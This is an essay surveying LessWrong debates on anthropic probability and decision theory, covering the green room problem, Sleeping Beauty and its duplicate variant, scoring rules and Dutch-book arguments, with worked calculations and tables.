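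To test this, dadadarren asked what you should do if you draw green and learn that all the others have already said Yes. Ape in the coat said that you are then the only Decider and should accept, using the 90% probability. dadadarren asked what makes you the only one, when the others' answers counted just as much as yours. Ape in the coat could reply that the others' choices are now fixed, so only yours remains, and that you might have drawn red. But then you have to work out what your choice controls before you can tell who the Decider is. You can't work that out from the list of possible observations, because someone sees green in every run whether or not the others have voted.

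### When one vote decides

Neal thinks one probability is enough. In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (December 2023), he objected that Ape in the coat lets one person hold two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat replied that "this person sees green" and "any person sees green" are different events. They are, but both probabilities are probabilities of Heads, and someone holding a green ball knows that both events have happened.

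Neal accepts the 90% and changes the calculation of what one person's Yes is worth. You can block the bet alone, but you cannot make it happen alone. Suppose each of the other people with green says Yes with probability p, independently of the rest. There are 17 of them on Heads and one on Tails, so the expected value of your Yes is

E(p) = 0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p.

| Chance that each of the others says Yes | Expected value of your Yes |
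|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 1% | −$0.05 |
| 50% | −$2.60 |
| 90% | −$2.88 |
| 99% | +$3.96 |
| 100% | +$5.60 |

The value is positive only when p is above about 95.5%. People who have agreed to refuse, and expect the others to do the same, have no reason to change their minds when they draw green. The +$5.60 holds only if everyone else is certain to say Yes.

Jessica Taylor gave a similar explanation in a comment on Ape in the coat's post. Suppose people who see green say Yes 1% of the time. Your vote matters only if everyone else who sees green says Yes. The chance of that is one in 10³⁴ on Heads and one in 100 on Tails. So if your vote is decisive, the coin almost certainly landed Tails, and you should refuse. If people say Yes 99% of the time, a decisive vote is no longer strong evidence of Tails, and you should accept.

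Both "everyone refuses" and "everyone accepts" are therefore stable, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. Taylor had proved a general result of this kind in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any observation, and CDT is causal decision theory. The best policy in advance is always one that a causal decision theorist who uses SIA could follow, but they could also follow a worse one. In the green room problem, refusing earns nothing and accepting loses $20 per run. The 90% probability doesn't determine which policy the group should adopt, so they have to settle that beforehand.

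Another commenter objected to Neal's advice to accept when everyone else will, arguing that if the money went to a charity, the charity would lose each time the players coordinated on Yes. Neal agreed about the loss, but calculated that if one player always refused while the others always accepted, the average loss would rise from $20 to $22.80, because the bet would go ahead only when that player had red. The commenter conceded the point.

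Ape in the coat objected that Neal had solved a more convenient problem, about inconsistent actions instead of inconsistent beliefs, and had assumed that people choose independently although they had time to agree on a plan. Neal replied that moving from 1/2 to 90% after drawing green is ordinary learning, and that the puzzle is whether people will then abandon the plan. I find Neal more convincing here, since Ape in the coat also accepts the 90%, and agreeing on a plan beforehand doesn't settle why each person should keep to it.

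In an earlier comment on Neal's post, Ape in the coat had asked what would happen if a single Yes were enough for the bet to go ahead, expecting this to defeat the analysis. Taylor answered that people with green should then say Yes occasionally. If each does so 1% of the time, at least one will say Yes in about 17% of Heads runs but only 2% of Tails runs, and the group gains about $0.48 per run. Ape in the coat agreed. The best rate is about 4.5%, which earns about $1.09 per run.

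Neal found the same effect by keeping the rule that everyone with green must agree and reversing the payments, so that the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. If everyone with green always accepts, the group gains an average of $20. If each accepts with probability 0.9553, the average rises to $21.09, because someone is more likely to refuse and stop the bet when 18 people have to agree than when two do.

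At exactly that probability, each person expects the same from accepting as from refusing. They have no reason to abandon the plan, but no reason to follow it either, which Neal calls "somewhat disappointing". dadadarren sees no problem, because a joint plan and a personal choice have different purposes and need not lead to the same action.

In these variants, the Decider's reasoning misses some of the options. Someone who starts from 1/2 and compares only "we all accept" with "we all refuse" will overlook the mixed strategies that do better. When people randomise separately, whether the bet goes ahead depends on how many of them have green, so heads and tails are no longer equally likely in the runs where it does. The comparison is complete only if everyone with green must act alike, as exact copies with no independent source of randomness would. Neal considers such copies too unrealistic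 to teach us much about actual people, but the Decider's reasoning works best in their case.

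## Whether probability needs a purpose, and whether it survives copying a person

Armstrong's decision theory (ADT) recommends the same vote in the green room problem as Ape in the coat's Decider. Under ADT, the people in green rooms evaluate a joint Yes vote using the even odds an outsider would assign. At those odds, voting Yes together loses $20 on average, so they all vote No.

ADT also applies to the personal $10 guess that Ape in the coat added to the problem. If everyone who sees green guesses Heads, together they win $180 on Heads and lose $20 on Tails, an average gain of $80. Like Ape in the coat, ADT therefore recommends guessing Heads and refusing the collective bet, but it doesn't use the 90% probability.

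The two authors disagree about why this is the right way to act. Ape in the coat uses 90% for one bet and 1/2 for the other, while Armstrong thinks the outsider's 1/2 and the aims of the people in the rooms are enough.

### Counting without betting

Some commenters on Ape in the coat's green room post held a view close to Armstrong's. One argued that if different bets make different probabilities relevant, a problem that doesn't mention a bet is underspecified. Ape in the coat replied that a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing Heads whether or not anyone bets on it, just as people can study binary algebra without owning a computer. Someone might also refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to its odds, such as having no money or hating to gamble. To test a probability without a bet, you can repeat the experiment many times and count the outcomes.

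That works for an ordinary coin, but in Sleeping Beauty someone has to decide what to count. Ape in the coat's simulation gave a third or a half, depending on whether it counted wakings or runs. Ape in the coat wrote that the correct answer depended solely on how one counts, and later told commenters that it was easy to talk about both "on average awakening" and "on average experiment". One commenter answered that you could also count only the odd-numbered wakings, if you valued only half your days. Running the simulation more times would not show which count to use.

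Ape in the coat has since given a reason to prefer the count per experiment, in the LessWrong series Probability Theory Fundamentals. The series defines an experiment as a sequence of trials with independent results, and the probability of a statement as the proportion of trials in which it is true. A list of wakings doesn't qualify as an experiment, because a second Tails entry always follows the first. Under these definitions, "Today is Monday" has no probability, because on Tails it is true at one waking and false at the other within a single trial.

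This definition is precise, but it partly settles the question by restricting what counts as a probability. A thirder could collect the wakings from many runs and repeatedly draw one at random, replacing it each time. The draws would be independent, and a third of them would be Heads. Ape in the coat can object that nobody makes such a draw in the experiment. But Beauty wants to know about the waking she is in now, and a count with one entry per run doesn't distinguish it from any other waking in the same run.

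### Probability as a score

In 2026 Armstrong described probability theory as the part of decision theory in which all you want is a good score for your estimates. His example was the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens has an error of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.09. Someone who wants the lowest expected penalty should report exactly what they believe.

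Suppose Beauty reports a probability q for Heads each time she wakes. Her penalty for each report is (1 − q)² if the coin landed Heads and q² if it landed Tails. If she adds up the penalties from all her wakings, she expects to pay

1/2 × (1 − q)² + 1/2 × 2q²,

which is lowest when q = 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each run, she expects to pay

1/2 × (1 − q)² + 1/2 × q²,

which is lowest when q = 1/2.

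| Beauty's report for Heads | Expected penalty, added up | Expected penalty, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Adding corresponds to Ape in the coat's count per awakening, and averaging corresponds to the count per experiment. Armstrong treats the choice between adding and averaging as part of what Beauty wants, as he did with the price of the coupon.

This makes some of the stranger results about anthropic probability easier to accept. Suppose Beauty can have the experimenters make a billion copies of her if the coin landed Tails. If she adds up penalties, her best report for Heads falls to about one in a billion. Armstrong says she has only changed how much her score in the Tails world matters, not the odds on a coin that has already landed.

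However, the scheme permits too much. One of the 2023 commenters mentioned minimising the product of the squared errors. Multiplying the two penalties on Tails instead of adding them makes the best report for Heads about 0.59. Beauty could aim to minimise that product, but few people would conclude that she thinks Heads has a 59% chance.

Both calculations also start by giving the coin a probability of 1/2, which a scoring rule can't supply. Ape in the coat can fairly say that this probability existed before anyone chose a score. Armstrong could reply that probabilities in general are more like measures of how much you care about each possible world, which he said was roughly his view when a commenter suggested it. But then two people who disagree about an ordinary coin, with no copies involved, are disagreeing about what they value. That is much harder to believe than that Beauty's number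 depends on her aims.

### One woman, two rooms

Armstrong's other argument from 2026 doesn't depend on bets or scores. He wanted a case without the amnesia of the original Sleeping Beauty problem, because amnesia might count as a loss of rationality. He also wanted the case to include an earlier person whose beliefs we can compare with later ones, which the incubator problem lacks.

In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On Heads they put her in room 1. On Tails they duplicate her and put one copy in each of two identical rooms. Everyone wakes on Monday remembering Sunday and learns their room number on Tuesday.

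Armstrong assumes a condition he calls simple Bayes. It applies whenever no possible world contains more than one person with your exact history, so you know which person you would be in each world. You then update on the fact that someone with your history exists. This extends a rule Armstrong defended in 2021 for universes without duplicates. Simple Bayes applies on Sunday, when there is only one Beauty. It doesn't apply on Monday, but it does on Tuesday, when the room numbers distinguish the copies.

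His first proof used conservation of expected evidence and included a step for Monday. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* needs only the law of total probability. Let R1 and R2 stand for Beauty finding herself in room 1 or room 2. On Sunday she knows that she will see exactly one of the two numbers, so

P(R1) + P(R2) = 1.

On Tuesday, someone in room 1 has the same history whichever way the coin landed, so simple Bayes leaves Tails at 1/2. Someone in room 2 exists only on Tails. Therefore

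P(Tails | R1) = 1/2 and P(Tails | R2) = 1.

Averaging these, weighted by how likely she is to see each room, gives

P(Tails) = 1/2 × P(R1) + 1 × P(R2) = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(R2).

But the coin is fair, so P(Tails) is 1/2 and P(R2) must be 0. That can't be right, because after half of all tosses somebody who remembers being Beauty on Sunday wakes up in room 2.

At least one assumption has to go, and the main theories drop different ones.

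| Rule | Heads on Sunday | Heads on Monday | Heads on Tuesday, in room 1 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | The law of total probability, from Sunday to Monday |
| SSA, counting the copies in each world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Simple Bayes on Tuesday |
| SIA applied to complete life histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Simple Bayes on Sunday |

The last rule is consistent throughout, but it gives a fair coin only a 1/3 chance of landing Heads before anyone has tossed it. Armstrong prefers ordinary SIA, under which the rules of probability fail only when the researchers copy Beauty. He thinks it would be much worse for them to fail between Monday and Tuesday, when she just reads a number.

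### "I saw room 1" and "someone saw room 1"

The most persistent critic in the comments is identifiable as Ape in the coat from a link to their own post in the Probability Theory Fundamentals series. They answered that simple Bayes is the faulty assumption. In 100 runs, Beauty is in room 1 after Heads 50 times, in room 1 after Tails 25 times, and in room 2 after Tails 25 times. When she learns that she is in room 1, she discards the last 25 runs. Tails accounts for 25 of the remaining 75, so its probability is 1/3. Averaged over both rooms, the probability of Tails is still correct, at 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

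Armstrong agreed that this calculation was correct for someone who starts at 1/2 on Sunday and updates step by step. He objected that someone who first considered the problem on Tuesday, and took in the whole history at once, would get 1/2. In ordinary problems, the answer doesn't depend on when you start. He wanted the same to hold here, so that once Beauty knows she isn't in room 2, it no longer matters that she could have been.

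Ape in the coat found this a bizarre way to reason about probability, arguing that if someone shows you that a coin landed Heads, you update on that without considering your past or whether you have a copy elsewhere in the universe. Armstrong explained that he was treating each possible world as fully determined, so two coin tosses make four worlds with a probability of 1/4 each, and evidence can only rule worlds out. Seeing room 1 rules out neither Heads nor Tails. He said he was moving away from this framework, but that Ape in the coat's 1/3 also depends on Beauty's history, because it accounts for her chance of having been the copy in room 2. Ape in the coat replied that the calculation doesn't involve histories or other people, since it would be the same if there were no copies and the coin determined how the researchers assigned her a room.

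That comparison assumes what Armstrong disputes. If the researchers assigned one woman to a room at random on Tails, room 1 would be empty in half of those runs, whereas in Duplicate Sleeping Beauty it is always occupied. Over 100 runs, there would be 50 women in room 1 after Heads, 50 in room 1 after Tails and 50 in room 2 after Tails. Ape in the coat's 25 and 25 depend on a step that picks which of the two women is you, which was also missing from the incubator. As a commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* argued, nothing in a purely physical description identifies either copy as the one future self of Sunday's Beauty.

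Simple Bayes is no easier to justify. Another commenter pointed out that it doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem, because it replaces "I saw room 1" with "someone saw room 1". On Tails, someone is certain to have seen room 1, but I may not have. Ape in the coat had relied on the same distinction in the green room problem. Armstrong accepted that he was conditioning on "someone saw room 1". He explained that his result showed that anyone who assigns anthropic probabilities has to give up some property of ordinary probabilities, not that SIA or SSA is wrong.

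### The sailor's child

Armstrong compared the choice between "I" and "someone" to selection bias, in which what you can infer from a fact depends on how you learned it. A sailor with girlfriends in Amsterdam and Boston tosses a coin. On Heads he has a child with one of them, chosen at random, and on Tails he has a child with each.

Suppose an outsider picks Boston at random, searches it and finds a child of the sailor's. This would always happen on Tails but only half the time on Heads, so the probability of Tails rises to 2/3. Suppose instead that the sailor says he has a child in Boston, and that if he had two children he would have picked one at random to mention. He was equally likely to name Boston whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of Tails stays at 1/2. Armstrong asked which outsider the child in Boston should agree with.

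Ape in the coat chose the one who searches, because on Tails the child was twice as likely to be born. Armstrong's rule also gives 2/3. The two disagree only when the same question is about Beauty's rooms. An outsider who finds room 1 occupied keeps the probability of Tails at 1/2, as in the incubator. An outsider who meets a randomly chosen occupant and learns that she came from room 1 lowers it to 1/3. Simple Bayes treats Beauty like the first outsider, while Ape in the coat's calculation treats her like the second.

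Ape in the coat treats the cases differently because the child might never have existed, whereas Beauty was going to wake up whatever happened. Armstrong said this seemed to make identical people reason differently from distinct ones. He could see the argument for that, but thought it "a tricky one". Ape in the coat answered that the kind of random selection matters. SIA works when you are randomly selected from possible people, and SSA works when you are randomly selected from actual people. Both fail when neither kind of selection happens, as in the Doomsday argument and cases of memory loss.

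### Deleted copies and false memories

Armstrong doesn't think that death causes the same trouble as copying. A commenter described Roulette Rory, who, if a coin lands Heads, has a 75% chance of dying before she can learn the result. She gives Tails 50% now but expects to give it 80% if she survives. The commenter asked why Beauty's probability can't change predictably too. Armstrong answered that Rory, unlike Beauty, who is certain to wake, has another possible future in which she observes nothing. Rory has a 62.5% chance of surviving, and 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, so her probabilities are consistent.

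A small change to the experiment gives her such a future. Suppose the researchers duplicate her on Heads as well, but delete one of the two before it wakes. There are now four equally likely outcomes, and in one of them she never wakes. When Beauty wakes, she lowers her probability of Heads to 1/3, and if she finds herself in room 1, she raises it to 1/2. These are SIA's answers, and they no longer break any law of probability.

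A commenter thought this version must be equivalent to the original, since a body that never observes anything is no more relevant than inert matter. Armstrong said he agreed with "about 75%" of this. He considers it a strong argument for SIA, but notes that a supporter of SSA could reply that the deleted copies merely change SSA's answer so that it matches SIA's. The case is more awkward for Ape in the coat, whose rule lowers the probability of Heads from 1/2 to 1/3 if Beauty might have been the body the researchers deleted, even though that body existed for only an instant and never woke.

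False memories can cause the same kind of contradiction as copying. In another commenter's example, if the coin lands Tails, Beauty is given a false memory of being asked how confident she is in Heads and answering "100%". If it lands Heads, someone really does ask her. In both cases, someone then asks, "Are you sure?" When she remembers the first question but hasn't yet answered it, she can be certain of Heads, because on Tails she would never be in that position. Once she has answered, her memories match the false ones, and she can no longer be certain. There is only ever one Beauty, so simple Bayes applies throughout, and the contradiction still arises. Armstrong accepted the example and said he counts false memories as anthropic, because you don't know exactly who you are. This is a reasonable extension of the term beyond copying.

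### A certain loss for one kind of halfer

A commenter on the same post gave a betting argument against keeping the probability of Heads at 1/2 on both Sunday and Monday. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses $6 on Heads and wins $7 on Tails. With Heads at 1/2, the bet is worth 50 cents, so she accepts. The experiment then duplicates the bookmaker along with her, so he never knows more than she does. On Monday, he offers a bet that wins $5 on Heads and loses $4 on Tails. If she still gives Heads 1/2, this bet is also worth 50 cents, and she accepts again.

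| Coin | Sunday's bet | Monday's bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$6 | +$5 | −$1 |
| Tails | +$7 | −$4 and −$4 | −$1 |

Beauty loses $1 whatever happens. If she had lowered her probability of Heads to 1/3 on Monday, the second bet would have been worth 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 4 = −$1, and she would have refused it. The commenter added that Dutch books have historically been an important argument for conservation of expected evidence. Someone who relies on them to defend that principle can't easily ignore one that counts against it.

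The argument assumes that the copies share one account, or at least that they all care equally about a fund that receives the money. If the machine also duplicated Beauty's purse, each copy would have $7 from Sunday and lose $4 on Monday. Each would then finish $3 ahead on Tails, so the loss would no longer be certain.

It also assumes that Beauty follows causal decision theory. Under ADT she still gives Heads a probability of 1/2, but she counts both copies' bets if the coin lands Tails, so she values Monday's offer at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 8 = −$1.50 and turns it down. Armstrong agreed with the commenter, and the exchange prompted him to return to decision theory.
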